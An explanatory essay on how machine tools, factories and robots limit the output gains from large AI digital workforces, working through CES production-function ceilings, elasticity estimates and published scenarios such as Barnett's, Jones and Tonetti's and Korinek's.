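# Robots, factories and machine tools as limits on what AI workers can produce

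## What digital workers can and cannot do without machines

A digital worker is a running copy of an AI system that does cognitive work through a computer and has no body. It turns computing power into decisions, designs, computer code and instructions. For some businesses, such as translation or bookkeeping, these are the whole product. Building a house, operating on a hip or making steel also takes something physical, such as a crane, a surgeon's hands or a furnace. A firm with spare computers can start more digital workers almost at once, but it cannot get more furnaces or robots that way. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, a newly trained AI system can run in millions of copies, but building that many humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. How much an economy gains from a very large AI workforce depends a good deal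 on this difference in speed.

Most jobs mix tasks that can be done remotely with tasks that cannot. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model classed about 34 per cent of the tasks as work a person could do remotely, but in only about 13 per cent of occupations were the five most important tasks all remote. If those labels are roughly right, digital workers could do some of the work in many jobs but could take over relatively few jobs entirely.

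### Capital, complements and substitutes

Physical capital means the durable things that people use in production, such as machines, robots, buildings, vehicles and power plants. Copper wire and electricity do not count, because production uses them up. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe production as physical actions performed by machines, each of which needs a human or AI operator. They argue that once AI can replace human cognitive work altogether, physical capital becomes the bottleneck of growth. They count computer chips as physical capital too, which is strictly speaking correct, since a data centre is a building full of machines. But under that definition, a shortage of chips would support their conclusion as well as a shortage of lathes would. It is useful to distinguish the two, because chips determine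 how many digital workers exist, while lathes help determine what those workers can get made.

An economy's stock of capital is the amount that exists on a given date, as distinct from what the economy produces in a year. Forethought cites official figures showing that US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently a slip). An economy can add to its stock only from its own yearly production or by buying from another economy's.

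Utilisation is the share of equipment's possible hours or capacity that is used. A lathe that runs for one eight-hour shift, five days a week, is in use for 40 of the week's 168 hours, or about 24 per cent. A second shift would double its yearly production without adding to the stock of machines, if the owner can find a second operator, more metal and a buyer.

A complement is an input that makes another input more valuable, as a lathe does for a machinist. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of one input caps output no matter how much the other grows.

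Epoch AI uses two episodes of mechanisation to illustrate what could happen to remote work. Machines transformed American farming, but farming shrank to 1 or 2 per cent of the economy because each further gain in food production added less to total output. Powered looms and spinning machines transformed British textiles, and the industry grew into a key part of Britain's economy. Remote work would shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, if the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work were below 1, and would grow, as textiles did, if it were above 1. With 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, US output roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. But the formula behind both results includes only remote and non-remote labour, so it cannot account for a shortage of machines.

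### The making of a pump

In an ordinary electric pump, such as one that moves water around a farm or a heating system, a motor spins an impeller (a wheel with curved vanes) inside a cast-iron housing, and the vanes fling the water outwards into a pipe. The work of supplying such a pump, from first sketch to installation, divides roughly as follows.

| Step | A digital worker does alone | A digital worker directs | A machine or a hand must do |
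|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Sizes the impeller and motor, draws the parts, runs simulations | | |
| Prototype | Decides what to measure, interprets the results | A technician who changes the set-up | Making the parts, fitting them together, running water through them |
| Purchasing | Compares quotes, places orders, chases late suppliers | | Producing and carrying the iron, copper and bearings |
| Casting the housing | Plans the order of jobs | Furnace controls, foundry staff | Melting the iron, filling the moulds |
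| Machining | Writes the cutting program | A computer-controlled machine tool | Clamping the casting, cutting the metal |
| Building the motor | Works out the winding pattern | An automatic winding machine | Stamping the steel core, laying the copper |
| Assembly | Writes the instructions | A person with a headset, or a robot arm | Fitting the bearings, shaft and seal |
| Final test | Judges pass or fail | The valves of the test rig | Connecting the pump and running it |
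| Delivery and installation | Plans the route, prepares the invoice | A driver, a fitter | Loading, driving, bolting down, wiring |

(A machine tool is a machine that cuts, grinds or forms metal parts, including the parts of other machines.)

AI workers can design simple parts fairly well without machines, but they have more trouble with products made of several parts. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on computer-aided design tasks from engineering practice. Working from written descriptions, it produced three-dimensional models that met the listed requirements in all 12 cases, though some had gaps or lacked mechanical connections that the lists did not cover. It did worse with engineering drawings of products that have several parts. Of three such products, one could be assembled, one had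 overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled completely. Three is a small sample, but a pump is this kind of product, and its parts must fit precisely. The impeller has to clear the housing by a narrow margin, and the shaft has to turn in its seal without leaking. Zou and colleagues conclude that a professional still needs to check the work.

A machine whose parts all fit together in a drawing may still not work. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked AI agents to design mechanisms such as clamps, winches and alarm clocks, then tested the designs in a physics simulation. Between them, four leading models solved 34 of 46 tasks. The strongest solved only 5 of the 15 most complex, and all four did worst where parts engage, slide, grip and release. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 tasks when it had feedback from a full system of simulated tests, but only 8 with a simpler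 set-up. In *CADWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 200 tasks in the design program FreeCAD, seven agents were much better at operating software in general than at reliably completing an engineering job.

These are failures of cognitive work, and better models may well fix them, but the right-hand column of the table would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used simulation because making and assembling each candidate is costly, and when they printed one of the designs, a person operated it.

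Suppose a new pump takes ten weeks from order to delivery, three of them for design and paperwork, and digital workers cut those three weeks to nothing. The customer still waits seven weeks. The saving is smaller for the thousandth pump of the same model, since nobody designs it again, and the rate of production depends on the foundry, the machine tools and the assembly bench. Digital workers can raise that rate indirectly, by redesigning a housing to need two cuts instead of five, which frees time on the machine tool for other housings, or by improving the schedule so that the furnace doesn't stand idle.

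### Three routes from thinking to making

The cheapest way for a digital workforce to produce more pumps is to make better use of existing equipment and people. A digital worker can watch the line through cameras, tell an assembler that a seal is going in backwards, and book maintenance before a bearing fails. Forethought guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, before counting any gains from robots. The estimate is the product of three rough factors: about 2 from workers performing closer to the level of the best, about 3 from better-run firms, and about 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs.

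None of the three factors accounts for equipment, which is a serious gap. The best firms may be ahead partly because they own better machines, in which case advice alone will not let the others catch up. Making ten times as many pumps also takes ten times as many castings, unless the design changes, and a foundry that already pours day and night cannot supply them. The tenfold figure is best read as a guess about labour and management in places where machines are idle some of the time.

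**Robots in place of human hands** would loosen a different limit, the number of people willing to do the job. An industrial robot (a programmable arm or similar machine in a factory) can fit bearings overnight without a human worker. But it needs both a controller good enough to handle the work and a body to control, and a country with a vast supply of controllers may have few robot bodies. Adding robots at the assembly bench also does not increase the foundry's capacity.

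Enlarging the foundry requires new factories, including factories that build more machines. This approach can raise output the most because the stock of machines itself grows. It starts slowly because the existing machines have to do the building, and a machine tool cutting parts for other machine tools can't cut pump housings at the same time.

Forethought expects the changes to arrive in roughly this order. AI-directed human labour comes first, because it needs only cognitive advances. Then come factories in which robots replace the people and collectively make more robots, and finally nanotechnology, which is far more speculative. In practice these stages would overlap, since firms already use robots and build factories, and a digital worker that improves a machine-tool plant's schedule helps everything else expand faster.

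### From chips to workers to output

This matters to a policy debate that is mostly about computer chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes these export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is industrial policy and partnerships that expand America's own supply of computing power, or compute. Chips matter for running AI as well as for training it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that the number an economy can deploy "hinges directly on its compute resources".

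Estimating how many workers a stock of AI chips is equivalent to requires some bold assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-5 processed each day around September 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would process about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's hardware equivalent to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a human an hour, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

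The interval is so wide that the central figure is unreliable, and the estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing the same computing power by a guess at what a human brain uses gives about 100,000. Despite this uncertainty, doubling the number of similar chips running the same model roughly doubles the number of workers they are equivalent to.

RAND puts the American lead over China in compute at roughly ten to one and infers that the United States can run proportionally more AI employees. A chart in the same commentary gives shares of 77 and 12 per cent, which is closer to six to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study in which the lead would be about eleven to one if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and advocates tighter restrictions.

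Ten times as many digital workers need not produce ten times the output. More workers lead fairly directly to more output in software and in the parts of AI research that need only computers. But RAND's examples also include drug discovery and industrial robotics, which need laboratories and robots. A country with ten times as many pump designers and the same foundries would get better and probably cheaper pumps, but nothing like ten times as many. Chips determine how many digital workers a country can run, but the value of those workers depends partly on physical capital. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the cognitive work humans do), but notes that China is pursuing a different approach.

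Much of the difference in economic models' results comes from how they treat physical work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 and lets AI do only cognitive tasks. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Wages outside cognitive occupations, such as those of construction workers and electricians, are 34 per cent higher than they would be without AI, as one would expect when physical labour becomes the scarce input. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

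Restrepo (2025) looks at the long run and assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, so growth follows the expansion of compute. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tries to describe the transition to such an economy. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He expects growth to be slower at first, with investors bidding up the price of existing machinery, idle factories coming back into use, and total production taking several years to double.

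The main disagreement is about how long the shortage of machines and manual labor would last. On the cautious view, physical work remains a complement that AI cannot supply, so it limits the gains from even a huge digital workforce. On the other view, AI that can think well enough will soon run the machines and build more of them, so the shortage delays rapid growth by some years but does not prevent it.

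## How much output digital workers can add while machines stay fixed

Economists usually approach this question with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common version keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same whatever the mix of inputs, so it goes by the name of constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

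Y is output, C is cognitive input (office workers and digital workers together) and P is physical input (machines and the people who work with their hands). If we choose units so that C, P and Y all equal 1 at the start, the weight a is the share of income that cognitive work earns at that point, provided each input earns what its last unit adds to output. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten, so σ = 0.5 becomes ρ = −1 and σ = 2 becomes ρ = 0.5.

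### The ceiling

Hold P at 1 and add digital workers without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and C raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero as C grows. The first term in the brackets disappears, which leaves (1−a)^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1−σ), output can never exceed

(1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

If σ is above 1, the first term grows without limit, and so does output. At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = C^a·P^(1−a), which also lets output grow without limit.

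When σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(a/C + (1−a)/P), which is the rate at which a workshop completes jobs that have two steps, one after the other. If thinking takes a third of the time and making takes the rest, infinitely fast thinking cuts the time per job by a third, so the workshop completes 1.5 times as many jobs.

With a = 1/3 and physical input fixed, output as a multiple of its starting level is:

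| σ | 10 times the cognitive input | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 126 | none |

The ceiling of 38 at σ = 0.9 is misleading on its own. A thousand times as much cognitive input raises output only 5.9 times, and reaching half the ceiling would take about 14 million times as much input. Whether σ is slightly below 1 or exactly 1 matters a great deal in theory but less for any digital workforce that companies could plausibly run in the next few years.

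The ceiling is proportional to P. Doubling the number of machines and hands would double it, and so would doubling the productivity of the existing ones, for example by running factories better.

Most of the dispute is about σ because the other number, a, is easier to estimate from wage data and affects the ceiling less. At σ = 0.5, raising a from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling from 1.33 to 2. With a held at one third, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 1.5 to 38.

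### Why σ is hard to measure

If an economy gets 10 per cent more cognitive input and nothing else changes, output rises by 3.1 per cent when σ is 0.5 and by 3.3 per cent when σ is 10. That difference is much smaller than the fall in output in an ordinary recession. With a thousand times as much cognitive input, output would be 1.5 times its starting level when σ is 0.5 and almost 300 times when σ is 10.

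Prices are more informative, because in the same example the price of cognitive work relative to physical work falls by about 17 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by about 1 per cent if σ is 10. Economists therefore often estimate elasticities from how relative wages respond to relative supplies. But these estimates describe only the range of relative supplies in the data, and nobody has observed an economy with 100 times as many accountants per bricklayer as today's. The formula uses a constant σ for mathematical convenience, and there is no particular reason to expect σ to stay the same so far outside the observed range.

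How much output digital workers can add also depends on how long firms have to adjust. A firm with too many designers and too few lathes can do little about it within a month, but over ten years it can redesign its products, buy different machines or leave the business.

### Barnett's estimate for remote work

Matthew Barnett used this formula for his 2025 Epoch AI estimate, which ranges from a doubling of output to a more than tenfold increase. He set a to 34 per cent, the share of tasks that GPT-4o labelled as remote. This treats every task as equally valuable, and he checked only a small random sample of the labels himself. In 2020, Dingel and Neiman used surveys of working conditions and found that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. If 46 per cent is the better figure for a, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from about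 1.5 to about 1.85.

Barnett has no direct measurement of σ, so he infers it, mainly from evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020. Output fell by about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and part of the fall came from people who stopped working. Barnett argues that output should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for work in person. He gets a σ of 12.9 by fitting the CES formula to US data since 2008, but says to take this figure with "a huge grain of salt".

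He also looks at the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour, reasoning that remote work mostly uses the brain. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after correcting for journals' preference for low estimates. His pessimistic lower bound is 0.5, which economists have used for the elasticity between food and everything else, since other goods are of little use to a starving person.

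Barnett assumes an increase in remote work that would mean tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that running ten billion of them continuously would need the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips at full efficiency. He also assumes that half of the displaced human workers move into non-remote jobs. If the change took a decade, doubling output would mean growth of a little over 7 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase would mean more than 25 per cent. He considers the tenfold increase more likely.

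"More than tenfold" understates the formula's results. At σ = 10, output rises about 31 times with 100 times as many remote workers and about 300 times with 1,000 times as many, before anyone changes jobs. It is hard to see how the same buildings, vehicles and factories could produce 300 times today's output, which is a good reason to doubt that σ could stay at 10 as the number of remote workers grows that much.

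The pandemic evidence is also weaker than it looks. Accountants who started working from home produced roughly the same accounts as before, so the economy did not end up with far more accountancy per bricklayer. σ measures how output responds to that kind of change. The pandemic does show that a lot of office work can be done anywhere. Barnett acknowledges that the share of tasks people can do remotely (a) may simply be very high, and replies that automating them would then still have a large effect. That is fair, but a high share and a high σ imply very different gains in output. If half of all work were remote and σ were 0.5, output could at most double.

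Skill also doesn't predict very well whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons and electricians are skilled but have to work in person, while many call-centre staff have little formal training and could work from home.

### The reply: a high σ today does not rule out a bottleneck

A published reply to Barnett makes a more general objection. An economy's σ is an average over many firms and products, and the weights in that average change as remote work becomes abundant, so a σ that is high today can fall below 1 later.

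A simple example is an economy that produces only accountancy and bricklaying. Remote work makes up three quarters of costs at accountancy firms and a quarter at bricklaying firms, and neither kind of firm can change its mix of inputs. Accountancy is 18 per cent of output, so remote work is 34 per cent of all costs, as in Barnett's data. Customers switch readily between the two products.

At first, extra remote work raises output easily. The economy does more accounting and less bricklaying, and non-remote workers move from bricklaying firms to the non-remote jobs at accountancy firms. An economist who measured σ at this stage would find a high value. Once every non-remote worker is at an accountancy firm, more remote work adds nothing. Output reaches this limit after a roughly sixfold increase in remote work, at 2.64 times its starting level (0.66 divided by 0.25). One version of the model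 in the reply, with slightly different assumptions, starts with a σ just above 10 and levels off at about 2.3 times the starting output.

The reply also objects to the evidence. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the rest, and heavy government spending supported output at the time. The 0.5 figure for food rests on a rough guess, and studies of how industries substitute between the things they buy from each other often find elasticities close to zero. If those studies are a better guide, the true elasticity could be lower than 0.5.

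The accountancy example shows that a high σ today is compatible with a low ceiling, but not that the ceiling is low, because the rigid mix inside each firm is also an assumption. Given enough time, a bricklaying firm could change its methods, for example by ordering finished wall panels from a factory. But the panel factory also needs machines, and low elasticities seem more plausible than high ones in the period considered here, before the stock of machines has had time to grow. Barnett's optimistic case makes more sense as a guess about an economy that has had a decade or two to rebuild itself around cheap cognitive work.

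### Moving office workers into physical jobs

Barnett's doubling of output at σ = 0.5 depends on people changing jobs. If a, the remote share of tasks, is 34 per cent and nobody moves, output can rise to at most about 1.5 times its current level. If remote workers are also 34 per cent of the workforce, and half of them take non-remote jobs when displaced, the non-remote workforce grows from 66 to 83 per cent of all workers. This increase of about 26 per cent raises the ceiling to 1.9 times current output. If all the displaced workers moved, the ceiling would be 2.3 times.

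These figures assume that every newcomer has the necessary tools. Suppose instead that physical input combines manual workers and machines, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the machines stay fixed, 26 per cent more manual workers raise physical input by only 11 per cent, and the ceiling is about 1.7. Even if every displaced office worker moved, it would be about 1.8. The equal weights are illustrative, and idle machines would reduce the shortfall, but it seems clear that retrained office workers add much less to output without equipment.

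The move could also be slow. Korinek and colleagues used US labour-market surveys from 2010 to 2019 to see where unemployed people found work. Of those who had worked in cognitive occupations, 19 per cent took a job in another kind of occupation. The share was 28 per cent for sales and office staff, but only 10 per cent for managers and professionals. Most of these people could still find another office job, so the figures probably understate how many would move if they had to, though a manager would still need more than a few weeks to become an electrician.

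### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts from the history of automation. It divides production into many tasks, all of them essential, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Within a task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper and automates the task once machines have improved enough to cost less than labour. Because the elasticity between tasks is below 1, the tasks that remain slow limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links.

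They apply this model to official US data on private business from 1950 to 2023. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, rose by 1.2 per cent a year. To find out how much of this came from automation, they needed the share of tasks that machines performed in each decade. No statistical agency publishes that, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and estimate when machines took over each one. By its estimates, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They also assume that firms tend to start by automating the tasks for which human labour is most expensive.

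On these figures, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept using machines only for tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Past growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks.

The figures for output, labour, capital and income shares are official statistics, but the results also depend heavily on less certain assumptions. At σ = 0.1 the lost growth falls from 87 to 57 per cent, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 134 per cent, which would mean that productivity had declined. If automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the advantage of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and describe the paper as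 preliminary.

The value of 0.3 for σ is an assumption with some support. Studies of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. In the model, this elasticity is higher than σ because firms can also change which tasks they automate, so the paper treats the estimates as an upper bound on σ.

They also point to the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 per cent, while computing power became far more abundant. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen. The evidence is useful because it covers a very large increase in a single input.

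The size of the fall, though, suggests a σ above 0.3. If effective computing input grew a thousandfold relative to output while its income share fell from 4.3 to 3 per cent, the two-input formula would imply a σ of about 0.95. At 0.3, the share would have fallen almost to nothing. Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the smaller fall because computers also kept taking over new tasks, which pushed their share back up. Digital workers would presumably take over new tasks too. The low ceiling at 0.3 therefore applies to a fixed list of automated tasks, and it rises as the list gets longer.

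When the list of automated tasks is fixed, Jones and Tonetti derive the same ceiling formula as above, with the income share of those tasks in place of a. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output, so making it infinitely productive would add only about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5. They assume that cognitive work as a whole accounts for a third of output, or half of what labour earns. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive would add 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 18 per cent at σ = 0.3 (the formula gives nearly 19).

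They also simulate the future, with capital and new ideas both accumulating. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

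An infinite income is a sign that the model omits something, and one omission is the difficulty of building machines. In the model, the economy invests a fifth of its output every year, and the new capital is useful immediately, whether it is chips or blast furnaces. The model's weak links are always tasks that people do, but a shortage of lathes would also hold back output, and probably sooner.

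### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 for the Anthropic Institute use a similar model over a much shorter period. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent. The productivity gain is roughly the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of work tasks that AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the gain each time they use it. In the "substantial" scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent by 2030.

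| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The share of tasks that AI affected in mid-2026, 14 per cent, comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, and the labour-market figures come from official surveys. The starting figure for use, 10 per cent, is a judgement based on US Census Bureau surveys of firms. The differences between the scenarios depend on assumed values for 2030, to which Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities.

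Their elasticity of 0.5 is also an assumption. It is based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates fall above and below 1.

The stock of machines does not stay fixed in any of the scenarios, and the extreme one needs 56 per cent more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in what its owners can charge for it. If it grew by only 1 per cent, output in the extreme scenario would be 21 per cent higher instead of 32 per cent, and the average wage would be 9 per cent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, output would be 43 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues do not report a case with no extra capital, but the gain would evidently be smaller still.

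The model also has only one kind of capital, so a data centre and a foundry are interchangeable. Korinek and colleagues justify their fairly generous assumption by arguing that automating cognitive work mostly requires computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two. That is reasonable for processing insurance claims, but less so for businesses where more cognitive work is useful only if a factory can produce more.

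Cognitive occupations employ 62 per cent of US workers, so if labour earns 60 per cent of all income, they earn about 37 per cent. By a rough calculation with the ceiling formula, unlimited cognitive input would raise output by about 60 per cent at σ = 0.5 if everything else stayed fixed. The extreme scenario achieves slightly more than half of that increase by 2030, but it needs a lot of new capital to do so.

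Faster research adds little to output. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI, partly because research also depends on physical tasks and partly because new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some ways research could speed up automation.

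In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities and use are growing. That may not be enough to tell which scenario is right, since the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Readers can enter their own assumptions in the tool that accompanies Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

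### Separate costs for thinking and for physical work

Restrepo's 2025 model has no lasting bottleneck of this kind, because enough computing power can eventually do any essential work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption, so that physical tasks require much more computing power than cognitive ones and some require an infinite amount. The change is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for computers, while things people find hard, such as playing chess, are easy for them.

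The economy completes L + Q/α units of a task, where L is human labour, Q is computing power and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is infinite for an essential physical task, only people can do it. Labour then keeps a positive share of income however much computing power there is, whereas in Restrepo's model that share falls to zero.

Bara illustrates this with an economy in which cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half. Computers take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. The numbers behind these dates are all assumed, and some are doubtful. Bara gives 10^22 as the world's AI computing operations per second, then uses the same figure as operations per year. If the computing requirements are meant as total operations per hour of human work, as they seem to be, correcting this would bring the second date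 forward from 92 years to about six. But the example has the equivalent of only 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would push the date back by decades. The example also assumes that computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, while Growiec and colleagues cite a doubling every six months for the computing power behind leading AI models. At that pace, with Bara's other numbers unchanged, 92 years would shrink to about 13.

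The example also uses the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is exactly 1, so output has no ceiling even while people do all the physical work. With equal weights, 100 times as much cognitive input raises output tenfold. The model is useful for thinking about who earns what, but it assumes an answer to most of the dispute about how much output can grow.

It also leaves out robots. It assumes that physical work needs more computing power than cognitive work but no arms, motors or vehicles, so enough computing power could do even bricklaying without any machinery. Growiec and colleagues model this problem more closely. Their formula has the same form as the one at the start, with physical capital as P and all human and AI thinking as C. They assume that σ is below 1 rather than estimating it, so the physical bottleneck they predict follows from that assumption.

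## Raising the output of existing factories and workers

Digital workers could raise the limit on output before anyone builds a capable robot, because factories lose some output when people lack information. For example, a planner may not know that a casting will arrive late.

### More from one machine tool

Suppose a pump maker uses a machine tool to cut pump housings and staffs it 80 hours a week. The machine cuts metal for 60 of those hours. It spends 8 hours waiting for late castings, 6 stopped by breakdowns and 6 being set up for new jobs. Each housing takes half an hour, so the firm cuts 120 a week, and its inspectors reject 12 of them. These figures are invented but plausible. The table below shows how digital workers could raise output, with each row including the changes above it.

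| Change | What a digital worker contributes | Good housings a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 108 |
| No late castings or breakdowns | Reorders the jobs, has fitters replace worn parts during set-ups | 133 |
| Rejects fall from 10 to 5 per cent | Traces cracks to the temperature of the iron | 141 |
| Cutting time falls from 30 to 24 minutes | Redesigns the housing and the path of the cutter | 176 |
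| The machine runs 160 hours a week | Plans the shifts, supervises at night | about 350 |

Better scheduling, maintenance, inspection and design together add 63 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the longer hours, which need a second crew. The firm can make this gain only once, because a week has just 168 hours.

These gains increase deliveries to customers only if the machine tool was the slowest step. If the foundry can pour only 150 housings a week, the last two changes add almost nothing.

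### Instructing people as they work

In the stage that Forethought calls "AI-directed human labour", manual workers would wear phones or other sensors, and digital workers would use the recordings to advise each person and improve whole factories. The digital workers could also track everyone on a large building project at once and change the plan when a crane breaks down.

An AI could guide a former bookkeeper through her first day assembling pumps. Through a headset, it could tell her which seal to pick up and in what order to tighten the bolts, and stop her when a camera shows that the shaft is crooked. She would probably be useful within days instead of weeks, but she would still be slower than an experienced assembler because speed and touch come from practice. This guidance would help less with welding than with packing boxes.

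Forethought thinks firms could in principle introduce this quickly, but the actual pace would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. Some workers will also object to a camera that follows them all day.

### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's tenfold estimate comes from multiplying three factors (2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more manual workers) and rounding the result down from 12.

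The estimated doubling of workers' productivity is based on US labourers' wages, which range from $13 to $26 an hour, and on studies within firms, which suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wages are weak evidence because they also vary with town, industry and years of service, and because the range compares the highest-paid workers with the lowest-paid rather than with the average.

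The studies of output are better evidence, but "the very best" here means three standard deviations above the average, or roughly one worker in 740. In one of the studies, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced only 1.2 times as much as the average worker. Doubling everybody's output would therefore require headset instructions to make the typical worker better than almost any worker today. Workers can raise output less where a machine sets the pace, because even a very skilled furnace operator can't make iron melt much faster. Forethought also allows for AI taking people beyond the best human performance. This is possible, but some of the improvement would come from better methods, which are already counted in the gain from better-run organisations.

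### How far apart plants are

The factor of 3 for organisations is roughly how much more productive top firms are than the average firm. Forethought considers a firm two standard deviations above the average, which is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive in the research it draws on. It uses two standard deviations rather than three because AI without advanced robots would do less to improve equipment. This choice only roughly accounts for the effect of better machines.

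In the average US manufacturing industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile of productivity produced about 2.6 times as much per hour worked as a plant at the 25th, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) figures covering 86 industries. *Dispersion in Dispersion*, by Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, cites an earlier finding by the economist Chad Syverson that the 90th-percentile plant produced about four times as much per worker as the 10th-percentile plant.

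Part of the difference is that some plants have more machinery per worker. Total factor productivity, measured here as output per unit of labour, capital and materials combined, is a fairer comparison when the stock of machines is fixed. On that measure, the 75th-percentile plant was only about 1.7 times as productive as the 25th. The ratio was about 1.8 among beverage makers and 1.3 among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers. The Bureau measures output by revenue, adjusted for changes in prices, so a brewery that charges more for a famous label can count as more productive without brewing more beer.

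The average gap was slightly smaller in 1987, at about 1.6 times. Computers and management software became far cheaper in the following decades, but the weaker plants did not catch up.

Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, surveyed 35,000 US plants in 2010 and 2015 about "structured" management practices, such as setting targets and tracking performance. They found that management accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in productivity. They also found that 40 per cent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm, so firms that evidently know how to run one plant well often don't run their other plants as well.

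If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 66 per cent more than the median plant from the same inputs. By a rough calculation, closing a fifth of that gap would raise the median plant's output by about 11 per cent. Management, research, information technology and workers' education together account for about a third of the spread in productivity, and closing a third of the gap would raise the median plant's output by about 18 per cent.

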